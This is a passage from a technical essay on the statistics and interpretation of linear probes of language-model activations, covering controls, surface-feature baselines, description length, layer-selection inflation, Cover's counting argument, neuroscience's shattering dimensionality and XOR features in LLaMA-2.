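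Random directions are also a common control for steering. Yu and colleagues pushed activations along their probes' directions and checked whether the models assigned more or less blame, as psychological theory would predict. They compared this with equally large pushes along a random direction and along the direction of a probe trained on shuffled labels. At 60% of the way through the network, steering along the probe's direction beat both controls and the unedited model in 33 of the 50 combinations of model, property and question. The shuffled-label direction is the harder control to beat. A random direction lies mostly where activations hardly vary, so a push along it may have little effect on the model. A probe trained on shuffled labels is a combination of real activation vectors, so its direction lies more where activations do vary.

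Random projections are less useful as a control. Yu and colleagues compressed the activations to 64 random combinations of coordinates and trained new probes on them, which generally did worse than the originals. We should expect this from any probe that reads a weak signal. With equal noise in 4,096 dimensions, projecting to 64 dimensions keeps on average 1/64 of the squared distance between the class averages. In the Gaussian example, this would lower the best possible accuracy from 98% to 60%. A probe that beats its random projection may therefore still be overfitting. A tie would be more informative, because it would show that the probe doesn't need thousands of weights.

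One control is to train the same probe on activations from an untrained network, which has the same architecture but random weights. N and d stay the same, so Cover's count does too if both sets of vectors are in general position, and any gap in held-out accuracy comes from what the network learned. The untrained score can be well above chance because random weights still preserve a lot of information about which words are in the input. This control doesn't separate truth from other things a network learns, such as how well known a city is.

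### Surface-feature baselines

To check whether a probe relies on wording or topic, a researcher can train a classifier on those features directly, without using the model. Yu and colleagues did this with TF-IDF, which represents a text by how often it uses each word, giving rare words more weight. Their probes beat this baseline at most layers in the three larger models, but not consistently in the two smaller ones.

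In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) found that a simple baseline beat a probe designed to test whether a model represents the option it doesn't choose. Gemma 4 31B read descriptions of small mazes and chose between two actions in each. The probe then had to use the model's activations to identify a state on the path not taken. It got both members of a matched pair of mazes right in 2.0% of 293 pairs, close to the 2.8% expected from guessing. A classifier that used seven features of the text and the model's choice got both right in 19.5% of pairs.

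A later version of the probe did far better, at 69%. But only two states were possible at the relevant step, one on each path, so a control that identified the chosen state and picked the other scored 82%. A probe can therefore appear to decode the unchosen path when it decodes only the chosen one, and controls with shuffled labels or random directions would not detect this.

Surface baselines matter most when the two classes come from different sources. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, studied probes meant to detect contamination, which is when the questions of a benchmark have leaked into a model's training data. Such a probe learns to separate benchmark questions from questions that the model probably hasn't seen. But if the second set is newer, the two differ in topic and style. Braun cites earlier work showing that, on several popular datasets, a classifier with no access to the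 model at all could separate the two sets well. (Heidari and colleagues face a similar difficulty, since their test prompts were real user chats on one side and benchmark questions on the other.)

The obvious remedy is to subtract the accuracy of a surface classifier from that of the probe. Braun tested this in simulations without any contamination and found that the rate of false alarms ranged from 3% to 99%, depending on the size of the analyst's control set. To avoid this, Braun looked at how the probe's accuracy changes from layer to layer. If A_l is the accuracy at layer l and S is the surface classifier's accuracy, we can choose weights c_l that add up to zero, so that

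$$\sum_l c_l (A_l - S) = \sum_l c_l A_l.$$

S cancels, so the choice of surface classifier no longer matters. This works only if the network represents surface features equally well at every layer. In simulations where deeper layers represented them better, the method raised false alarms 72% of the time. Braun therefore also subtracted the layer-by-layer profile of a placebo comparison matched to the real one in surface separability.

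On real models, the placebo profile varied by up to 29.1 accuracy points across layers, so subtracting it was necessary. But its standard deviation was 1.3 to 1.56 times that of the shuffled-label distribution used for the test. Independent errors add in quadrature, so the total error was 1.6 to 1.9 times what the test had assumed. A test on baseline-corrected accuracy has to include the baseline's sampling error as well as the probe's. Including both raised the p-value of Braun's only significant result from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

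### How many bits do the labels cost?

Accuracy ignores how hard it was to learn a labeling. Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed a measure that includes the difficulty in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020). Imagine sending the labels to someone who already has the activation vectors. Without a probe, each two-class label costs one bit. One way to save bits is to send the labels in blocks. The first block costs one bit per label. Both sides then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next block, and so on. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so the total is

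$$L = n_1 + \sum_{i > n_1} -\log_2 p_i(y_i),$$

where n₁ is the size of the first block and p_i comes from a probe trained only on earlier blocks.

For 400 labels chosen by coin toss, the total code length is at least 400 bits on average, however many weights the probe has. In the Gaussian example, with retraining after 25, 50, 100 and 200 statements, it is about 300 bits if the probe's probabilities are well calibrated. Memorizing labels doesn't shorten the code, because each label is encoded before the probe trains on it. Overconfidence can lengthen the code, since a label to which the probe gave probability 1/1,000 adds about ten bits.

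Voita and Titov measured description length on Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, using a neural-network probe whose default settings had given low selectivity. They reported that description length was more stable than accuracy and didn't require tuning the probe first. Like selectivity, description length doesn't identify what the probe is using.

### When a probe finds nothing

The code length of each block falls as the probe learns, so description length in effect summarizes a learning curve, which plots held-out performance against the number of training examples. The curve itself is useful when a probe fails.

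After the problem with the two-state paths, Sion redesigned the mazes so that a probe couldn't find the unchosen continuation by elimination. The probe's accuracy on it was then 0.479, where guessing gives 0.5. The model might not represent the unchosen path, or the probe might be unable to find it even if it does. Sion had planned a positive control, a task the probe should be able to do, in which it had to pick the first state on the chosen path from twelve candidates. Its accuracy was 0.399, below the 0.80 Sion had required in advance, so Sion declared the null result inconclusive.

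Part of the trouble was the layer, which Sion had first selected using scores that were themselves near chance. The rest was a shortage of data. The activation vectors have 5,376 coordinates, and the learning curve for the positive control was still rising steeply:

| Training examples (mazes) | Examples per coordinate | Accuracy on the positive control |
|---|---|---|
| about 218 | 0.04 | 0.394 |
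| about 421 | 0.08 | 0.621 |
| about 852 | 0.16 | 0.752 |

The probe scores each candidate by combining the activation vector with a vector for the candidate, so the middle column is only a rough equivalent of the load. With more mazes, accuracy on new mazes rose to 0.886. If Sion had stopped at 218 mazes, the positive control would have failed badly, even though the model plainly represents the property. Many probing studies have about 218 examples.

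The larger training set also made the original null result easier to interpret. The probe now passed its positive control, reading the continuation of the chosen path with accuracy 0.756, but it reached only 0.521 on the unchosen path (p = 0.18). This is some evidence against a signal as strong as the one for the chosen path, but much weaker evidence against a faint one. As in the Gaussian model, a fainter signal takes many more examples to find, so a null result with a passed positive control rules out only signals of roughly the control's strength.

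### How much can 100 test statements show?

Suppose that a probe's true accuracy on new statements is p. Its measured accuracy on n independent test statements has standard error

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With 100 test statements, the standard error of a probe's accuracy is 5 percentage points if the probe guesses and 3.5 if it is 86% accurate. If a researcher's probe gets 86 of the 100 right, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 78% to 91%. She can be sure that the probe beats guessing, but she can't rank it against another probe that got 82 or 90.

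The formula assumes independent test items. Sion's 711 usable test mazes came from only 174 families of near-copies, so Sion based the significance tests on family averages. If the researcher's 100 statements were 20 facts in five phrasings each, the standard error could be up to √5 times as large, or about 11 percentage points for a probe at chance accuracy.

Choosing a layer by its test score inflates the result further. Suppose she trains a probe at each of 32 layers, none of which contains information about the labels, and reports the best test score. If the 32 scores are independent, the best will be about 2.07 standard errors above 50% on average.

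| Test statements | Standard error | Average best score of 32 useless layers | Score that the best exceeds 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 points | 60% | 65% |
| 400 | 2.5 points | 55% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 53% | 55% |

A probe that guesses at random gets 60 or more out of 100 right only 2.8% of the time. With 32 such probes, there is a 60% chance that at least one will.

Hong and Quan's random labels let us check this on real activations. With 1,000 test predictions per layer, the best layer beat the average layer by 3.0, 4.5 and 3.5 points in models with 28, 36 and 40 layers. If scores were independent across layers, the expected gap would be 3.2 to 3.4 points. All three averages were slightly under 0.5, as one would expect if the same random labels were used throughout, because averaging over layers doesn't remove the chance effect of a single labeling.

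When layers do contain a signal, their probes tend to make the same mistakes, and this reduces the inflation. If any two layers' scores have correlation ρ, the best of 32 equally good layers is on average

$$2.07\,\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

standard errors too high. For layers that are all 86% accurate, with 100 test statements, the best score will average about 93% if ρ = 0, 91% if ρ = 0.5 and 89% if ρ = 0.8.

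Layer selection can't explain every best-layer result. Heidari and colleagues reported an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of each model, using 100 test prompts of each kind. With that many prompts, a useless probe's AUROC has a standard error of 0.041, so the best of 32 such probes, one per layer, would average about 0.58. They also averaged over ten different test samples, which makes a chance result of 0.7 even less likely.

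A separate validation set avoids the problem. If there aren't enough examples for one, the researcher can shuffle the labels, train all 32 probes, record the best score and repeat this a thousand times. If fewer than 50 of the thousand shuffled searches match or beat her real best score, the result is significant at the 5% level, even after accounting for the search over layers. She has to retrain the probes after each shuffle. In Braun's simulations, a test that kept the fitted probe fixed and only resampled the test items raised false alarms up to 9% of the time, compared with 2% for a test that retrained the probe.

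## If a probe succeeds on new examples, does the model encode the concept linearly?

Suppose the researcher's probe gets 95 of her 100 held-out statements right, and wording, leakage and the search over layers don't explain the score. The probe has then found a real regularity in the activations. That doesn't establish that the model encodes the concept linearly, because a hyperplane can also separate properties that have no direction of their own in activation space. Cover's theorem shows how many such properties there can be if we count kinds of text instead of single texts.

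### Counting conditions instead of examples

A set of k yes-or-no features, such as whether a text names a speaker or contains the word "not", divides texts into 2^k groups, which neuroscientists call conditions. The centre of each group is its average activation vector. A label that depends only on the features is a Boolean function of them, and there are 2^(2^k) such functions.

With two features, coded as a = ±1 and b = ±1, we can always write the four centres as

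$$c(a,b) = c_0 + a\,u + b\,v + ab\,r.$$

The vector u is the average effect of the first feature and v is that of the second. The vector r is their interaction, or how much the effect of one depends on the other. If r = 0, the effects add, so the centres form a parallelogram and hyperplanes can produce 14 of the 16 functions, as with the corners of a square. If u, v and r are linearly independent, however short r is, the enlarged centres are also linearly independent and all 16 functions are separable, including XOR.

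With more features there are more interactions, and the gap between the two cases widens quickly.

| Features k | Conditions | Boolean functions | Separable if the features add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 14 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 | 104 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 | 1,882 |
| 5 | 32 | 4.3 billion | 94,572 |

If the centres are in general position, every function is separable when d is at least 2^k. A probe with 4,097 weights could therefore produce every Boolean function of 12 features, which have 4,096 conditions. Thirteen features have 8,192 conditions, just under 2d, and the probe could produce 51% of their functions. With 14 features, it could produce fewer than one in 10^900 of the functions. These counts don't depend on the number of training examples.

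The count assumes that the texts in each condition stay close to their centre. Suppose instead that they are normally distributed around it with variance 1 in every direction, and that the K = 2^k centres for k binary features are perpendicular vectors of length ℓ. For a function that is true in half of the conditions, the best probe points along the sum of the centres, each multiplied by its label of ±1. That sum has length ℓ√K, and its dot product with each centre is ±ℓ², so every centre lies at a distance of ℓ/√K from the hyperplane and the probe's accuracy is Φ(ℓ/√K). Reaching 98% takes ℓ = 4 for two features, 11 for five and 128 for twelve. At width 4,096, a text is typically at a distance of about 64 from its centre. Probes could therefore compute all the functions of two or three features even if ℓ were much smaller than this distance, but all the functions of twelve features would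 require ℓ to be about twice as large as it.

Such a probe does just as well on new texts from the same conditions, because their activations fall near the same centres. Held-out accuracy therefore can't distinguish a concept the network has learned from an arbitrary function of other features.

### Shattering dimensionality

Neuroscientists ran into this problem while decoding the activity of groups of neurons. One early analysis covered 237 neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember two pictures and their order. The 24 conditions combined four possible first pictures, three remaining second pictures and two kinds of memory test. The researchers estimated how many of the 2^24 (about 17 million) ways of labelling the conditions with two labels a linear decoder could produce. This count grew as they included more neurons, and it reached the maximum once they added artificial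 neurons resampled from the real ones.

If each neuron responded to only one aspect of the task, the neurons' activity would span at most 1 + 3 + 3 + 1 = 8 dimensions, counting the bias. C(24,8) is 781,312, less than 5% of the total. The estimated number also fell on trials where the monkeys made mistakes, so the extra dimensions may have mattered for behaviour.

Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, turned this into a measure called shattering dimensionality. Their monkeys saw one of four images and had to either release a button or keep holding it. The right action and the reward for each image depended on a hidden context, which switched without warning after 50 to 70 trials. The four images and two contexts give eight conditions, which can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways. Shattering dimensionality is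 the average accuracy of a linear decoder over all 35 divisions, three of which correspond to context, reward and action. If those three features added, the centres of the responses to the eight conditions would be the corners of a box, and only seven of the 35 divisions would be separable: the three features and four "majority votes" among them.

A high value means that a decoder can read almost anything from the neurons, so it is not surprising that it can read the context. Bernardi and colleagues note that if the eight centres were at random positions, a decoder would still recognise the context on new trials, even though the positions reflected nothing that the contexts have in common. They therefore also tested cross-condition generalization, in which a decoder is trained on some conditions and tested on others. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys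 and recurrent neural networks* gives the example of a decoder that learns to tell red circles from red triangles and is then tested on blue ones. If the centres are random, accuracy on this test is at chance.

The formula for four centres shows when a decoder passes. Train a probe for feature a on plenty of texts that all have b = +1. It learns the direction u + r, but among texts with b = −1 the classes differ along u − r. If u, v and r are perpendicular and the scatter is equal in all directions, the probe's accuracy on those texts is

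$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{|u|^2 - |r|^2}{\sqrt{|u|^2 + |r|^2}}\right).$$

The table takes |u| = 3. The probe's accuracy on new texts with b = +1 is above 99.8% in every row.

| Length of r | Accuracy on a when b = −1 | Accuracy of a probe for XOR along r |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 50% |
| 1 | 99.4% | 84% |
| 2 | 92% | 98% |
| 3 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 8% | over 99.9% |

With |r| = 2, a probe for a transfers well and a probe for XOR is also accurate. Bernardi and colleagues call a shape like this a distorted square. They found this combination in the hippocampus and both prefrontal areas they recorded, where several variables passed the cross-condition test while shattering dimensionality stayed high.

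Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, followed two macaques learning an XOR task from the first day of training. The animals saw a colour and then a shape. A blue square or a green diamond led to a reward, and the other two combinations did not. In the first of four learning stages, a linear decoder could already read colour, shape and their XOR from the prefrontal neurons. By the last stage, decoding of colour and shape had worsened, shattering dimensionality had dropped, and decoding of XOR showed no detectable change (p = 0.81).

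Wójcik and colleagues explain the change with two models. In one, each neuron responds to a random mixture of colour, shape and XOR. In the other, neurons respond strongly only to XOR. A decoder can read XOR in both, but only the second model passes the cross-condition test for XOR. As the monkeys learned, the recordings became less like the first model and more like the second. The XOR decoder's accuracy alone would not have shown whether the monkeys had learned the rule.

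### XORs of arbitrary features in a language model

Some interpretability researchers suspected that in language models, as in the early-stage neurons, wherever a probe can read two features, another probe can read their XOR, even when the model has no apparent use for it. One researcher thought this was absurd and tried to refute it with LLaMA-2-13B (width 5,120), but the experiments confirmed it.

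The data were 1,500 statements about which country a city is in, such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada", and 1,500 negated ones. The experimenter put "Alice:" in front of half of each set and "Bob:" in front of the other half. Each statement had three features: the speaker, whether it contained "not", and whether it was true. The experimenter took the activation vectors at the final full stop in layer 14 and trained logistic probes on 80% of them. At a load of about 0.47, only accuracy on the 600 held-out statements could be informative. Probes for the XORs of these features were perfect or nearly perfect on the held-out statements.

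The XOR of truth and negation is meaningful because it indicates whether the city is in the named country, which a model presumably needs to know before it can judge a negated statement. The XOR of speaker and negation is the important case because nothing about a statement seems to depend on whether it is either Alice's and affirmative or Bob's and negated.

A further test subtracted the average of the affirmative statements from each affirmative vector, and the average of the negated statements from each negated vector. In the notation above, with a for the speaker and b for negation, the centres become a(u + br). Probes could no longer detect negation, because it had become the XOR of the other two patterns, but they could still detect the XOR of speaker and negation, which lies along r. If the effects of the two features had simply added, r would have been zero and this probe would have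 failed. The result also held when the name came at the end of the statement, and when the text was a random passage followed by "true" or "false" and then by "banana" or "shed".

A probe can score 75% on the XOR without an XOR direction, because answering "yes" whenever the speaker is Alice or the statement contains "not" is right in three of the four conditions. When the experimenter shuffled the weights inside each of the model's parameter matrices, probes could still read speaker and negation, but the XOR probe did no better than this 75% baseline. Another researcher tried a similar test on a different model, using the speaker's name and the sentiment of product reviews. Probes scored above 90% on each feature and at most 75% on the XOR. That researcher called the result preliminary, but it suggests that the finding doesn't hold for every model and every pair of features.

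(The shuffled model also produced probe accuracies well below 50%, which shouldn't happen on independent data. A likely cause is that the statements were balanced before the split. If five of the ten statements about India are true, and the training set happens to contain all five, the test set contains only false ones, so a probe that has learned to associate India with truth gets them wrong.)

### Why is the XOR there?

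If interactions were as strong as the features themselves, |r| would equal |u|, and a probe trained on data where b never varies would drop to 50% accuracy when b changed. Probes usually transfer better than that. In the same experiment, a probe for truth trained on Alice's statements worked on Bob's, though a probe trained on affirmative statements did worse on negated ones. So r seems to be small for truth and speaker and larger for truth and negation, which would make sense if the model uses the XOR of truth and negation. The principal components are also consistent with interactions being weaker than features, since negation appeared along the first and speaker along the third, but their XOR was visible only from about the sixth onwards.

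The experimenter doubted that the XOR arises by chance in a large network, because the shuffled model didn't have it. The explanation they tentatively favoured is that a trained model computes many useful features, some of which correlate slightly with combinations such as "Alice and not", and a probe can add up these weak signals.

A reply in the discussion that followed suggested a simpler mechanism, in which the model may compute each feature slightly differently when the other is present. Attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, spread a fixed total of attention over the earlier tokens. A head that picks up both "Alice" and "not" therefore picks up less of each when both are present. This makes r nonzero without any part of the model computing an XOR. The counting argument supports explanations of this kind, because exact addition would be a special case,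 and any consistent departure from it is enough for a probe to succeed if the clusters are tight.

Other replies proposed that the XORs are useful. A model might compute many combinations in early layers, before it is clear which ones later layers will need, and leave most of them unused. This resembles reservoir computing, in which a fixed network with random connections mixes its inputs and only a linear readout is trained. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* reports simulations of such a network in which 99.9% of 1,000 neurons responded to a combination of two task variables. If models compute XORs for this reason, the unused ones should become rarer in models that training has compressed. The thread doesn't establish which explanation is right.

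The experimenter also worried that a model with XORs of all its features would have exponentially more features than anyone had thought. If n features vary independently, the features and all their XORs, including those of three or more features, make 2^n − 1 functions, none of which is a weighted sum of the others. At width 4,096, linear probes can output exactly +1 or −1 in every condition for at most 4,096 such functions. That is enough for 12 features and all their XORs, or for 90 features and their 4,005 pairwise XORs. The limits are looser for classification, which needs only the correct sign. But an experiment that varies three features involves only seven functions, and success on those is no evidence that the layer also contains the XORs of hundreds of features at once.

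### Separability from a fixed nonlinear map

Cover's measurements φ don't have to come from training. His count also applies to the activations of a network whose weights weren't chosen for the task.

The nonlinear steps do the work. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations*, prove that a linear map, with or without a shift, leaves separability unchanged as long as it sends different points to different points. They then show how the next step can improve it. A common nonlinearity is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero. If g is any linear function with a shift, then

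$$\text{ReLU}(g) + \text{ReLU}(-g) = |g|.$$

Before the ReLU, g and −g sum to zero, but after it they sum to |g|, which a linear probe can use. For the corners of the unit square, g = x₁ + x₂ − 1 gives |g| = 1 at (0,0) and (1,1) and 0 at the other two, so a linear probe on two ReLU units can solve XOR. Wei and colleagues use pairs like this to separate points in a narrow band from points outside it. The nonlinearity can also undo existing separations, so they work out conditions under which it keeps those and adds new ones.

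Random weights often work too. Suppose a ReLU unit has input γ + αa + βb, where the weights α and β and the bias γ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Its output is an additive function of a and b only if the input has the same sign in all four conditions. This requires |γ| ≥ |α| + |β|, which has a probability of about 22%. So if a layer also passes on the original features, as language models do by adding each layer's output to its input, one random unit has about a 78% chance of making all 16 functions separable. With four random units, the chance that none of them works is about 0.2%. Wei and colleagues cite several proofs from 2022 and 2025 that extend this idea to general data, with the required width depending on how the classes are arranged.

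Häberle and Bölcskei studied scattering networks, which pass a signal through layers of fixed filters with a nonlinearity after each. They showed that such networks with a high separating capacity are easy to construct, but that pooling, which merges neighbouring outputs, generally lowers it.

These results are about separability, which may not be enough for a probe to succeed, as the shuffled LLaMA shows. The XOR there could have been separable in exact arithmetic, but with an r too short to stand out from the variation between cities and countries. Another reply in the same discussion tested this by passing vectors of independent ±1 features through ten random ReLU networks that also carried their inputs forward. Probes couldn't read XORs unless the input contained many copies of each feature. In a layer with many independent features, a probe has to detect each pair's interaction among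 those of all the other pairs, and copies of the features make that interaction stronger.

So a probe that scores above 50%, or even 75%, on new examples of a combination of simple features doesn't show that training produced the combination. Comparing it with a probe on a shuffled network tests this directly. In the LLaMA experiment, this comparison showed that training had made the XOR readable, but not why.

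### Representation and accessibility

The experimenter said that a model "linearly represents" a feature if a probe can classify it accurately, and noted that the term usually means more. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, give the two meanings separate names. Let z₁, …, z_m be the values of m features for a text. A layer has linear representation if its activation vector is a weighted sum of fixed directions,

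$$x = z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 + \dots + z_m a_m.$$

Features are linearly accessible from activations x if, for every feature i, there is a probe vector b_i such that b_i · x is within some small error ε of the feature's value z_i. Linear representation is a different property because it concerns how the activations are built rather than what a probe can recover.

A model can represent a feature that a linear probe cannot read. Suppose three features have the directions (1,0), (0,1) and (½,½), and exactly one is active at a time. A nonlinear rule can tell which one is active, but no line separates the third direction from the other two, because it lies halfway between them.

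A linear probe can also read a property that has no direction of its own. If the vectors for two features add and their clusters are tight, a probe for "both are present" can be perfect on new texts, because AND is one of the 14 linearly separable Boolean functions of two inputs. The probe's success shows only that the layer contains the two features. A researcher could find a perfect probe for "Alice and negated" and wrongly conclude that the model has a concept for the combination.

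Garg and colleagues show that the two properties also differ in how many neurons they need. Suppose at most q of the m features are active in any text. Classical results show that a width proportional to q log(m/q) is enough if any decoding method is allowed. Garg and colleagues prove that linear probes need a width of at least about (q²/log q) log(m/q), and that a width proportional to q² log m is enough. The lower bound also applies if the probe has a bias and only has to classify each feature as present or absent.

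The q² comes from interference. The output of the probe for feature i is

$$b_i \cdot x = \sum_j z_j\,(b_i \cdot a_j),$$

so every other active feature adds an error of b_i · a_j. If the errors could all have the same sign, each must be below ε/q to keep the total below ε. Random directions in d dimensions have cosines of about 1/√d, and roughly exp(dε²/4q²) of them can meet this condition for every pair. At width 4,096 with ε = ½, this gives about nine million features if four are active at once. With eight active it gives only about 55, fewer than the 4,096 perpendicular directions that would avoid interference entirely. Interference usually cancels in part, so a real layer could hold more than this worst case allows.

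The vector that reads a feature can also differ from the vector that represents it. Suppose "cat" has the direction (1,0) and "happy" has the direction (1,1). The probe vectors (1,−1) for "cat" and (0,1) for "happy" read both features perfectly, because each is perpendicular to the other feature's direction. If a researcher steers the model by adding the "cat" probe vector to its activations, the reading for "cat" rises by 2, but the reading for "happy" falls by 1. Adding (1,0) instead would change only the "cat" reading. If the features are independent, the difference between class averages estimates the direction (1,0). A mass-mean probe uses this difference, so it can be better for steering even when a logistic probe is more accurate.

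Held-out accuracy is evidence of accessibility. It says less about representation, which is the part that linear encoding needs.

### Are concepts easier to read in wider models?

*The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* trained linear probes on models of several families and sizes to distinguish prompts with positive emotions from prompts with negative ones, then tested them on emotions that weren't in the training set. Accuracy was clearly higher for models with more than 2,000 dimensions than for those with fewer. The paper concludes that models can represent abstract concepts linearly only if their activation space is large enough.

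Extra probe weights alone can't explain this. They make the training set easier to fit, but in the Gaussian model they lower held-out accuracy if the distance between the classes stays the same, because the probe picks up noise from more directions. The table gives the accuracy of a class-mean probe with 400 examples. In the second column, |μ| is 2 at every width. In the third, |μ|² grows in proportion to width and reaches 4 at width 4,096.

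| Width | Same signal at every width | Signal grows with width |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 95% | 68% |
| 1,600 | 92% | 75% |
| 4,096 | 86% | 86% |

So the wider models must separate the emotions more clearly. Width could be the reason, since it leaves more room for features that don't interfere. But the wider models also have more parameters, and several are newer and had more training text, so they may have learned the emotions better. The smaller models in the paper's plot include GPT-2 XL and a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the larger ones include Llama 2 7B. Neither Cover's count nor the interference bounds make 2,000 dimensions special, which slightly favours better learning over width as the explanation.

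Saglam and colleagues' comparison of scientific abstracts also suggests that model quality matters, because three models of width 4,096 gave different results. Neither study separates the effect of quality from that of width. An experimenter could do so by training models of different widths to the same language-modelling loss, or by probing one model throughout training, as its quality changes but its width stays fixed.

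### What a successful probe is good for

A probe that does well on independent held-out examples, with a proper baseline, shows that the layer contains information about the label and that one weighted sum can extract it. The text itself also contains this information, but often in a form that no linear rule could use. In those cases, the network has converted the information into a linearly usable form by that layer. The information is also available to the next layer, which starts by taking weighted sums. A probe's accuracy can be compared across layers and models, given the precautions about layer selection and sample size.

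For some uses, success on new examples is enough. A monitor reads a model's activations while it runs and raises an alarm if, say, a prompt looks harmful. It works if its score predicts harm on the prompts it will be used on, whether the model has a "harm" direction or the probe combines five simpler features. At width 4,096, the probe adds only about 4,096 multiplications per vector, since the model computes the activations anyway.

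Accuracy on a balanced test set can still mislead because harmful prompts are rare. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 prompts are harmful, and a monitor flags 95% of harmful prompts and 1% of harmless ones. For every 100,000 prompts, it will raise 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones. The monitor would be poor for blocking users automatically, but good for choosing about 1,100 prompts for a slower, more expensive check.

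Claims about what the model does need more evidence. We could test whether later layers use the information by intervening on the activations, for example by removing the probe's direction and measuring how the output changes. Testing the probe on data in which some feature takes a value it never had in training would show whether the probe has found the concept's own direction or a mixture of that direction and the concept's interactions with other features.
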